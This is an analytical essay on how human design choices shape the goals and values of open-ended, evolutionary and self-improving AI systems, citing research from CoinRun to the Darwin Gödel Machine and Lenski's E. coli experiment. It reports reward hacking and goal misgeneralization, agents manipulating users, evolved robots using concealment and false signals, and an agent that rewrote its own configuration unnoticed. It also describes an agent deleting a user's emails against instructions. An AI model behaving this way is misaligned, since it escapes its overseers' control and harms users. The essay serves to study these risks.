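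The figure of 10^18 makes the space of goals look less restricted than it is, because every statement describes the current state of the world. A goal can require that an opponent is holding the yellow sphere, but it can't require the agent to return the sphere to whoever held it first, because the vocabulary can't refer to the past. Adding colours and shapes would multiply the number of goals without removing this restriction.

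An XLand agent does not choose its goal either. It receives the goal as an input, and training rewards it for pursuing whatever goal it receives, so it learns something closer to following instructions than to having a value of its own. It also developed habits that persisted across goals. For example, it would tag another player who was holding an object relevant to its goal, regardless of what that player intended. Tagging removes a player from the game for three seconds. Nobody programmed this habit, but the drift towards competitive games may have encouraged it. If so, a more cooperative curriculum would have produced less of it.

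| System | What the generator can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Five features of the terrain, up to a maximum | The walker's body, physics, the reward, the score limits |
| PAIRED (mazes) | The positions of the agent, goal and obstacles | The grid, the moves, the reward for reaching the goal |
| XLand | Terrain, objects, opponents, and goals within the vocabulary | Physics, controls, the vocabulary, how to choose validation games |

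### The same reward, a different goal

In these systems, humans still determine the reward or the vocabulary for writing it. The reward alone doesn't settle what an agent will pursue, because the choice of environments can give it a different goal, as with the corner-seeking mouse.

The best-known evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in the style of Sonic that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent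 across training runs with different random seeds.

An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so its score can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59% might conclude that the agent pursued the coin slightly more often than not, when it hardly pursued coins.

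It is hard to say exactly what the agents were pursuing instead. In training the coin always lay beside a wall, so "move right" and "go to the wall" fit the evidence equally well. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall permeable. Their agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the actor walked straight through it in all 114 trials in which the agent got that far. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it doubtful that the agent had a single goal.

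Langosco and colleagues produced similar errors in other games. In one maze game, they rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young's maze agents were influenced more by shape, so the feature that prevails probably depends on details of the network and the task. In another game, agents used keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them helped the agents earn rewards. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

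Fairly small changes to the training levels can prevent the error. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

The original game's creators put the coin at the far right because they were copying a familiar kind of game and wanted it to be simple, not because they wanted agents that like running to the right. Like the simultaneous updating in Nowak and May's simulation, the coin's position influenced the result without reflecting a preference about values. Nobody specified the goal of running right, and anyone who wanted a coin collector would not want it, but it depends on a design choice about as strongly as a goal can.

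### Using regret to correct the goal

Training on high-regret tasks can make such accidents less likely. Ordinary training may never correct the corner-seeking mouse, because the mazes that expose its mistake are rare. A generator that maximises regret would keep producing those mazes, because the mouse can lose nearly the full return of 1 in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training prevents the error. If an agent that can see the whole maze comes within some margin of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, its average return is within the same margin of the best possible, whatever mix of mazes it later faces.

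Real generators fall short of this ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them in three games: the mouse with its cheese in the corner, a mouse whose cheese usually lies on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests. They varied the share of exposing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With randomly selected mazes, agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the intended goal in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded well below that. The best combination edited existing mazes to make similar ones and calculated regret exactly. With it, agents learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

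Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute this for small mazes, but nobody can for most realistic tasks. The practical alternative is to use the best return the agent has achieved in that maze so far. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and now reliably opens one. Its estimated regret is zero but its true regret is two, so the generator drops a maze that the agent still needs. With these estimates, the maze-editing method did worse in the keys game than training on random mazes.

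The generator also has to find an exposing maze before it can produce more. When the initial mazes included none, the editing method could work only if its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. People decide which edits are possible. They also have to specify the reward correctly in the rare mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that they do.

An agent trained on high-regret mazes depends less on where somebody happened to put the cheese and more on the reward that the designer wrote. Better generators of this kind should therefore make the agent's goal match the designer's more closely, which would strengthen the designer's hold on the agent's values.

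### Training without human examples

Language models can now write their own practice problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them, and hoped that such systems could eventually improve "entirely without human intervention". Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model either sees two of these and works out the third, or writes a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code and checks the answer.

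The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in four out of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.5. If it succeeds only once, the proposer earns 0.875, and if it never succeeds, the proposer earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a preference for tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver rarely solves. The formula serves the same purpose as POET's limits and XLand's filter.

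A 7-billion-parameter model's combined score for coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model at the time, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it.

"Zero" refers only to the data for this stage of training. The model had already learned from a large body of text and code, most of it written by people. That starting point mattered a lot, since the same procedure raised one model's score by about 10 points but raised the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by only 3. The Llama model also occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". Neither reward was given for such thoughts, so they may well have come from the base model, although a few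 examples can't establish that.

The checker is the other large human contribution. Zhao and colleagues chose Python because it can check whether an answer is right. They banned certain software packages for safety. To keep checking simple, they also ran each program twice and excluded those whose output varied by chance. The model can invent any task that passes these tests, but it can't get a reward for a good answer about whether an apology is sincere unless someone first decides what counts as good.

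Successors have tried to extend the method beyond problems with checkable answers. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where no fixed rule can verify an answer, and instead takes its rewards from the generation process itself. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the model that poses challenges and the model that solves them. *SPADE* (2026) has models train in synthetic environments that a computer can execute. These systems change the checker, but somebody still has to choose what replaces it. (Models that judge which tasks are interesting raise a related problem.)

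The main published objections concern what happens when the replacement is weak. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that self-play collapses unless something controls which data enter training and ties the reward to reality. It adds that a language model used as a judge is limited by its own competence. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about language tasks, which often have no reliable automatic check. It also notes that SPICE, which draws its tasks from collections of documents, still depends on text that people wrote.

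Long runs of self-training can also change a model's behaviour in ways its developers would not want. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites one study that attributes stalled progress to a problem generator that had learned to exploit its reward, and another in which an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety alignment. The second finding gives some support to the idea that systems left to themselves move away from the values people gave them. It doesn't show that the new behaviour was independent of people, because people had built the starting models and the rules by which the agents changed.

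### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want to go beyond tasks that a computer can check. Their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) argues that future agents should learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from effects in the environment. At present, people often rate an AI system's answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits a system to what its raters already understand. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about the plan.

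The environment supplies many measurements, and something has to determine which count as rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could do this. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a published reply, quotes their passage, in which the network takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment, and the reward adapts "in a user-guided manner". For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might reward a lower resting heart rate and more sleep, and change the balance if the user complains of being tired. A small amount of human guidance could thus direct a large amount of learning.

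This proposal removes human examples and advance ratings but deliberately keeps human preferences. Silver and Sutton present this as a safety advantage. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they expect user feedback to help correct a reward that turns out badly, and real-world delays, such as the time a medical study takes, to slow reckless progress.

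Critics doubt that the correction would work. In the published reply and its discussion, they argue in part that reinforcement learning had its great successes in games such as chess and Go, where an agent could hardly earn a reward by cheating, whereas an agent rewarded for a user's satisfaction could try to manipulate the user. One commenter points out that people sometimes refuse an easy reward, as when a captured revolutionary accepts torture instead of giving up a secret, and suggests that evolution made people care, in part, about the state of the world itself. If so, designers might be able to build something similar, but nobody in that exchange has worked out how.

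*Experience Is More Than Reward* makes the more basic objection that Silver and Sutton do not explain which observations should become rewards, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. In the fitness example, training late at night might lower the user's heart rate but also reduce their sleep by an hour. The environment provides both measurements, but it can't determine how large a drop in heart rate is worth an hour of sleep. The user might decide, or the people who build the network might, perhaps without noticing, when they choose the data it learns from.

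## Novelty and interestingness: who judges what is worth keeping

A curriculum that keeps every task an agent can learn from will keep many dull ones. A search without a final goal therefore needs a way to decide which results are worth keeping. Researchers have used formulas for novelty and, more recently, language models to estimate what people would find interesting. Either method can bring human values into the search, though not always the designer's own.

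### Rewarding difference

Novelty search is an evolutionary method that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, whether or not they get closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested it on a simulated robot in a maze. For comparison, they also evolved robots with a conventional fitness function, which scored each robot by how close to the goal it finished. The maze has dead ends near the goal, and a robot stuck in one gets a high score, so evolution keeps copying it. To escape, its descendants would first have to move away from the goal, which would lower their scores.

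Novelty search replaces this score with the average distance between a robot's behaviour and the most similar behaviours so far:

novelty of x = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest behaviours, drawn from the current population and an archive of robots that were highly novel when they appeared. Once several robots have finished in the same dead end, another robot that finishes there scores close to zero.

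In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the goal. Selection by the conventional score did so in 3 runs, and random selection in 4. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than robots selected for walking far. At first it rewarded each new way of falling over, but after a while a robot could do something new only by staying upright.

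Novelty was the explicit incentive here, but the robots' own incentives could be quite different. Successful robots typically drove straight through the maze.

### Describing behaviour

The formula needs a measure of distance, so somebody has to decide how to describe behaviour. Suppose three robots start at (0, 0) and the goal is at (20, 10). Robot A passes through (0, 10) and finishes at (10, 10). Robot B passes through (10, 0) and also finishes at (10, 10). Robot C passes through (10, 0) and finishes at (20, 0). The squared distances between their behaviours are:

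| Description of behaviour | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | 0 | 200 |
| Halfway and final positions | 200 | 200 |
| Distance from the goal | 0 | 0 |

If only the final position counts, B is a repeat of A, but if the route counts too, B is new. If the robots are described only by their distance from the goal, all three are the same.

Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position in their main experiments and then tried the alternatives. When they recorded its position 200 times along its path, novelty search still solved the maze consistently and about as quickly. When they used distance from the goal, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in very different parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal.

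They had chosen the final position because they cared about where a robot ended up, not how it got there. Their goal was not part of the score, but it still influenced their choice of description. This influence is much weaker than a fitness function's, because the description treats the goal like any other place. But a designer could use the description to affect values. If it records how much food an agent gives away, the search will probably produce both generous and selfish agents, but if it records only how far they walk, the search can't distinguish them.

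When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, a robot could wander into the empty space outside and finish somewhere new each time without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the conventional score succeeded in 2. Rewarding novelty alone can produce endless trivial variety wherever a world has room for it.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

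A widely used definition of open-endedness excludes some of this variety by requiring that results also be learnable. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) imagine an observer who sees a system's results one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting result T after seeing the first t results, and let E be the average over chance events in the system.

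*Novelty* means that, for an observer who stops learning at any point, there is always a less predictable result further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

*Learnability* means that seeing more results makes any given future result easier to predict:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. They would hold, for example, if the observer's error in predicting result T after seeing t results were always T − t. After 10 results, the error would be 10 for result 20 and 20 for result 30, so later results are harder to predict. After 15 results, the error for result 20 would fall to 5, so seeing more results improves the observer's predictions.

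A television that shows random static is not open-ended, because once an observer has learned the statistics of the static, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the television keeps switching to new and unrelated kinds of static, it remains novel but isn't learnable, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues call the choice of observer a "free parameter of great importance". Suppose a system designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn from them, while a superintelligent alien could understand them but might find nothing new. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student. Similarly, the Go-playing program AlphaZero is open-ended for expert players, who keep finding its play surprising and can learn from it. It isn't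 open-ended for an average player, who eventually can't follow it, or for an oracle that already knew the perfect strategy and so would never be surprised.

The observer also decides which features of a result matter, by choosing how to measure error. For example, a research student reading another laboratory's papers will probably ignore the font and study the methods. Hughes and colleagues treat this choice as the observer's idea of what is interesting.

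Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that gives more weight to simpler explanations, but they leave the question open. Even if these observers agreed about what can be predicted, they could still disagree about which features are worth predicting.

An outside observer only classifies the system, so replacing the student with the alien would not change the aircraft. The observer affects what the system produces once its judgements guide the search. Hughes and colleagues call an observer in this role a proxy observer, and researchers now often use a language model as one.

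### Asking a language model what is interesting

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue that handwritten formulas consistently fail to capture what makes a task interesting. Even a curriculum based on learning progress, which favours tasks where the agent's success rate is changing, could keep a robot rearranging silverware indefinitely. Language models have learned from a great deal of text in which people describe what they find interesting or boring, so Zhang and colleagues used one to judge tasks.

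They first tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 boring variations, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible tasks. Each task had a weight, based on the agent's learning progress, that determined how often the agent practised it. The researchers gave the language model GPT-3 some example judgements and a list of what the agent could already do, and had it label other tasks as interesting or boring. They multiplied the weight of each task it labelled boring by 0.001.

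If all 105 learnable tasks had equal weights, 86% of the agent's practice (90/105) would go to the boring ones. If every task were labelled correctly, the adjustment would reduce this to 0.6% (0.09/15.09).

Zhang and colleagues compared three curricula in Crafter and two other simulated worlds. The table shows the median number of tasks learned over ten runs:

| World | Random tasks | Learning progress alone | Learning progress with a language model |
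|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, a grid of rooms | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time in the first two worlds, or 60% in the kitchen. The Crafter totals include boring tasks. Of the 15 interesting Crafter tasks, agents learned 3 when training tasks were chosen at random, 9 when they were chosen by learning progress alone, and 14 when the language model was also used.

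The Crafter result shows that GPT-3 could recognise a distinction that the researchers had already drawn. In the kitchen, a later model, GPT-4, also proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The other two curricula used randomly generated tasks, most of them too hard. Some of the improvement in the kitchen may therefore have come from GPT-4 proposing feasible tasks, whether or not people would find them interesting.

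*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a later system, has language models write the training environments as well. It starts with an archive of a few tasks described in English. A model receives some similar tasks from the archive, including failed ones, and proposes a new task. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an attempt. A check compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. If the task passes, a robot trains on it, and the task joins the archive as a success or a failure.

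With the same ball and moving target, one program might therefore reward the robot for hitting the target with the ball, while another penalises it for touching the target. Faldor and colleagues have removed a large restriction, since POET could vary only the terrain, but they still supplied the first tasks, the physics simulator and a robot with six possible actions.

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC are designed to use human judgement, only some of which comes from the designers. The designers choose the model and write its instructions, but its judgements of what is interesting are mostly learned from other people's writing. A designer who finds cookery dull might therefore build a system that keeps proposing cookery tasks. Its results would be partly independent of the designer's preferences but would still depend on other people's.

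Zhang and colleagues also expect any such judge to become unreliable when a system optimises against it. A task generator trained to earn high ratings might learn to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting but people don't. They suggest updating the judge with more human feedback, which would bring in still more human judgement.

### Evolving agents built from language models

In OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, the agents are new networks trained by reinforcement learning. Other researchers build their agents from pretrained language models, which carry human values before any selection takes place. Sheth and colleagues observe that recent open-ended systems use these models partly because the models have absorbed an implicit understanding of human preferences.

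*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves agents that rewrite their own code. It starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a new version of itself. The new version joins the archive if it meets a minimal criterion, which is that it runs and can still edit code.

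As in *Hyperagents*, the related 2026 system, agents with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children would have a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 20% and has no children would have a weight of 0.20, making the weaker agent twice as likely to be the next parent.

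Over 80 steps, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of editing existing Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive or without self-improving agents did worse.

The underlying language models stayed frozen, so evolution could change an agent's tools, prompts and working methods, but not what the model had learned about honesty or harm. The agents also couldn't change the rule for selecting parents. New instructions could still change how an agent behaved. Like the handwritten ancestors in Tierra and Avida, the model was a starting point that people supplied, although it contains far more and was trained by people outside the experiment.

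An agent's benchmark score is weak evidence of its values. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms*, instead select agents for how well they fit social norms. Each agent in their system, EvolutionaryAgent, is a language model with a written personality, occupation and set of views. Half of the 20 starting personalities are unattractive, including one that seeks personal gain at other people's expense. Another language model scores each agent on its actions and its answers to a questionnaire. High scorers produce offspring that replace the low scorers. The offspring have a mixture of their parents' traits, some of which a language model rewrites.

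The simulation runs from 2000 to 2050 and introduces a new norm each decade, such as making good education available to everyone (2000), protecting the environment (2020) and strengthening democracy (2040). Li and colleagues want norms to develop through the agents' interactions, with experimenters supplying only a starting point and a direction. In their main experiments, though, they set every norm and question in advance to make the results reproducible. In a freer version, new norms depend on the behaviour of the best-scoring agents and on the experimenters' vision of a democratic society in which technology has ended poverty.

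The populations adapted fairly well when the norms changed, while the scores of agents using two other methods fell. Li and colleagues think this is because a varied population probably has some members that already suit the next norm. Selection still passes on a human preference, as it does in dog breeding, and here the researchers wrote that preference down.

The scores partly measure how agents describe themselves. In one example, the question was how agents helped technology to strengthen democracy. The judge gave 5 to a "Quantum Reality Architect" who described partnerships with local government, and 3 to an "Augmented Reality Experience Designer" who offered virtual tours of government buildings. Selection may well favour agents for describing themselves well to the judge, whatever they would do in practice. The scores also depended on which model was the judge. GPT-4 was the strictest,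 and its ratings were the closest to human ratings.

### Comparing the three routes

Human values can enter these systems through the measure of novelty, the judge, or the pretrained model from which the agents are built.

| System | Measure of novelty | Judge | Agents built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search in the maze | Final position, chosen by the researchers | None | Small new networks |
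| OMNI and OMNI-EPIC | Left to the judge | Language model | New networks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | None | Coding benchmarks | Frozen language models |
| EvolutionaryAgent | None | Language model that scores fit to norms | Language models |

Removing one source of human influence doesn't remove the others. Absolute Zero, for example, used a Python program to check answers, so their correctness didn't depend on anyone's taste, but its model had already learned from human text.

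The pretrained model may largely determine what agents are like in a short evolutionary run, while the judge has much more influence in a long one. Suppose a language model gives 1 in 1,000 agents a ruthless personality, and a judge gives ruthless agents twice as many offspring as the rest. If children inherit the trait reliably, the odds that an agent is ruthless start at 1 to 999 and double every generation. About 3% of agents are ruthless after five generations, and just over half are after ten.

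This calculation would fail if the language model softened ruthless personalities whenever it rewrote them, because each generation would move back towards the model's usual output. The judge also can't spread a trait that the model never produces.

An experiment could separate these influences by changing only the judge or only the pretrained model. Li and colleagues tried several of each, but they mainly compared the resulting scores. Those scores may not be comparable, since one judge's 5 may not be equivalent to another's. To compare the agents' values, researchers would need to test the agents' choices, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents.

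### Could the judge evolve too?

A designer might try to remove human taste by letting the judge evolve along with the agents, but something would still have to determine which judges survive. If people select judges by how well they predict human ratings, human preferences still guide the selection indirectly. If judges survive when the agents they favour survive, the rules of the world determine which judges remain, as in the worlds with implicit fitness.

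If nothing selects among judges, a judge could change its standards until it approved of whatever the agents already did. Hughes and colleagues rule out a similar case by requiring an observer to set its measure of error without knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could throw away the system's results and invent others that it found novel and learnable.

A system can sometimes raise its own standards without human ratings. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the Go program AlphaGo can be seen as its own observer, because it trains against its current strategy and learns from what it discovers. As it improves, it has to play better to win. But the rules of Go, which people wrote, still define winning.

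The best argument for an evolving judge is that the designer's original preference might fade over many generations. Suppose each new judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with its predecessor's, and the differences are random. After n generations, the correlation with the first judge is 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.35 after 10 generations and 0.005 after 50. By then, we could infer almost nothing about the designer's original preference from the current judge's ratings, although the designer would still have chosen how judges could change.

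That result holds only if nothing pulls the judges back towards the original preference. In the freer version of EvolutionaryAgent, the experimenters' vision influences every new norm, so that influence doesn't fade. If the same frozen language model wrote each new judge, its human training would probably have a similar effect.

Some deployed agents can already change the instructions that guide them. Sheth and colleagues cite a report about OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in its behaviour only two weeks later. No one had chosen the new instructions, but a language model trained on human text had presumably written them.

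## Results the designers neither expected nor wanted

The OpenClaw agent's nightly additions to its own instructions surprised the people who ran it. Such surprises are the most natural evidence that evolved or self-modifying systems are independent of their designers' choices, and researchers who work with digital evolution have seen many. Lehman and colleagues asked their field for examples, received 90 and published 32. They conclude that robust models of evolution "do not blindly reflect the desires and biases of their creators". The examples are good evidence that evolution can produce results the designers neither foresaw nor wanted, but whether they are also evidence of independence depends on what caused the surprises.

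### Meeting the criterion and missing the point

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. He selected them for their average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or move like snakes. Instead they evolved tall, stiff bodies and covered ground by falling over. Some added a somersault to get further.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a rigid tower 10 metres tall tips over during a ten-second trial. Its centre moves 5 metres sideways, so its average speed is 0.5 metres per second. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much, and neither needs any coordination. In a 100-second trial, the same fall would average only 0.05 metres per second. The length of the trial, which a programmer might set just to save computing time, therefore helps determine whether falling beats walking.

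Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures then evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which improved their scores nearly tenfold without jumping. In another project, researchers used evolution to repair faulty software, and one program got a perfect score on sorting tests without sorting anything.

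These results depend heavily on what the designers did, even though nobody foresaw or wanted them. Sims's creatures fell over because Sims rewarded average speed, and a careful enough reader could have predicted this from the rule. In Ecoffet and colleagues' terms, the explicit incentive differed from the ideal objective.

Selection pressures that nobody designed are better evidence that evolution can escape its designers' choices. Early researchers who evolved computer programs found that the programs kept growing and filled up with code that did nothing. This code protected the programs from harmful mutations. If a program has 20 working instructions and no others, every random change alters a working instruction. If it also has 80 useless instructions, four changes in five do no harm, so more of its offspring work as well as it does. Selection therefore favoured padding, although the fitness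 function had no term for it and the padding eventually greatly slowed evolution. Similarly, when researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it fell to zero, because most mutations are harmful in the short run. Lehman and colleagues describe this as evolution having its own "agenda", distinct from the programmer's. But the mutation rate doesn't collapse when selection is less focused on short-term improvement, so the agenda still depends on the set-up.

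In the example closest to values, small wheeled robots earned fitness by finding food and avoiding poison, and could signal with a blue light. When the researchers made the robots compete, they expected the robots to keep their lights off near food. Some still lit up, but drove behind the food so that others couldn't see them. In other cases, when robots had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to show blue beside the poison. The competition the researchers created rewarded concealment and false signals, although they hadn't asked for either.

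### Values that change after the check

Sheth and colleagues ask how the values of an open-ended system are "encoded, amplified, and transformed" by the whole process. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment that shows how far the transformation can go. In a simulation called Aevol, digital organisms could release a molecule that helped their neighbours but put themselves at a disadvantage. The researchers first kept the disadvantage small, so that releasing the molecule would evolve, and then increased it. Most populations soon stopped releasing the molecule, but a few continued, and did so again when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting populations.

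In these populations, the genes for cooperation had come to overlap with genes that the organisms needed to live, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. Cooperation therefore persisted when conditions changed from favouring it to penalising it. The trait had escaped the designers' current incentives, but it was still a product of their earlier ones, because they had reduced the penalty for cooperating to get cooperation in the first place.

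If values can change during a run, a check made at one time may not hold later. Sheth and colleagues express this with an alignment loss, L, which is low when a result fits human values well. An observer with the knowledge available at time t certifies results whose expected loss is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some time t′ and a later time t*,

E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] ≤ ε but E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ*)] > ε

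where Mₜ is the observer's state at time t, and Aₜ′ and Aₜ* are the results produced at the two later times. The ruthless agents in the previous section are an example. Their share doubled from about 3% after five generations to 6% after six. An inspector who tolerates up to 5% would pass the population at generation five and fail it at generation six, although the rules had stayed the same and the first inspection was accurate.

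Sheth and colleagues also cite an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory. It went on with its task, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

The formula shows how certification could fail, but not how often it will. As Sheth and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't follow from the definition of open-endedness, and a population could just as well become kinder after the inspection. They recommend continuous checks, which would let people's values keep influencing the system. They also worry that people might gradually adapt their preferences to what a system produces, in which case a later check might succeed because the people had changed.

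### The argument from chance

Small changes early in an open-ended process can have effects that spread and grow, which makes its results hard to reproduce or explain. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey, for example, evolved fear of predators under some random seeds and attraction to them under others. This suggests a different argument that an AI's values can be free of its designers' choices, since chance may determine which values evolve.

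Biologists have argued about this since 1989, when the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again to "see if the repetition looks at all like the original" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). Gould thought it would not, and doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would appear again in a million replays.

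Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two different experiments: one restarts life from identical conditions, and the other makes a slight change at the outset and follows its consequences. In a simulation, the first amounts to changing the random seed and the second to changing the design or the ancestor. The argument from chance needs outcomes to be sensitive to the seed. Sensitivity to the design or the ancestor would count against independence, because even a small choice by the designer could then matter a great deal.

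The longest experiment of the first kind began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. The populations live in identical flasks with a little glucose. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample they can later revive. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

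Lenski expected the 12 populations to evolve in different directions, according to *The New Science of Evolutionary Forecasting*. They mostly changed in the same ways. All 12 evolved faster growth, larger cells and much higher fitness, and many of the same genes changed in several populations, though rarely through exactly the same mutation. They also differed in some ways, such as mutation rate, which became much higher in half of them.

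After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which is in the medium but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The population's numbers then rose several-fold. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other population in the experiment had evolved this ability after another 20 years.

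Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's past and replayed their evolution thousands of times to find out whether the ability came from one rare mutation or from a longer history. The ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so something that happened before then had made it possible.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, traced part of that history by adding the first citrate mutation to bacteria from different periods. In the original ancestor, it seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, too little to compete with the much better mutations then available. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, and in 5 of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. By the time it finally succeeded, it raised fitness by about 2%, and competing mutations had become less beneficial. Mutations that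 helped the bacteria use glucose had prevented them from evolving to use citrate for thousands of generations, until later mutations made it possible again.

### How a design sets the odds

Nobody could have predicted which of Lenski's flasks would change, or when. Chance determined both, but it could act only on what the experimenters had put in the flasks.

Leon and colleagues trace the citrate to the medium's original recipe, from 1950. Bacteria need only about 10 micromoles per litre to help them absorb iron, but the inventors used 1,700 because the extra citrate improved a method of isolating mutants with penicillin. Other laboratories then used the recipe for other purposes without changing the amount. Lenski's experiment also used only 139 micromoles of glucose per litre, so each flask contained about 12 molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. The glucose was deliberately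 low to keep the bacteria sparse, which made it less likely that some would evolve to live on the waste of others.

The glucose level therefore reflected a preference about how the populations should evolve, while the citrate level was left over from someone else's experiment. Together they created a large supply of unused food. Without the citrate, selection would not have favored the mutation that let bacteria feed on it.

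Experimenters can also change the odds on purpose. Blount and colleagues mention a separate study that obtained new citrate-eating *E. coli* under prolonged and intense selection for that ability. The odds in Lenski's own flasks are also uncertain, because a result of 1 in 12 is compatible with a true chance per population from about 0.2% to 38%.

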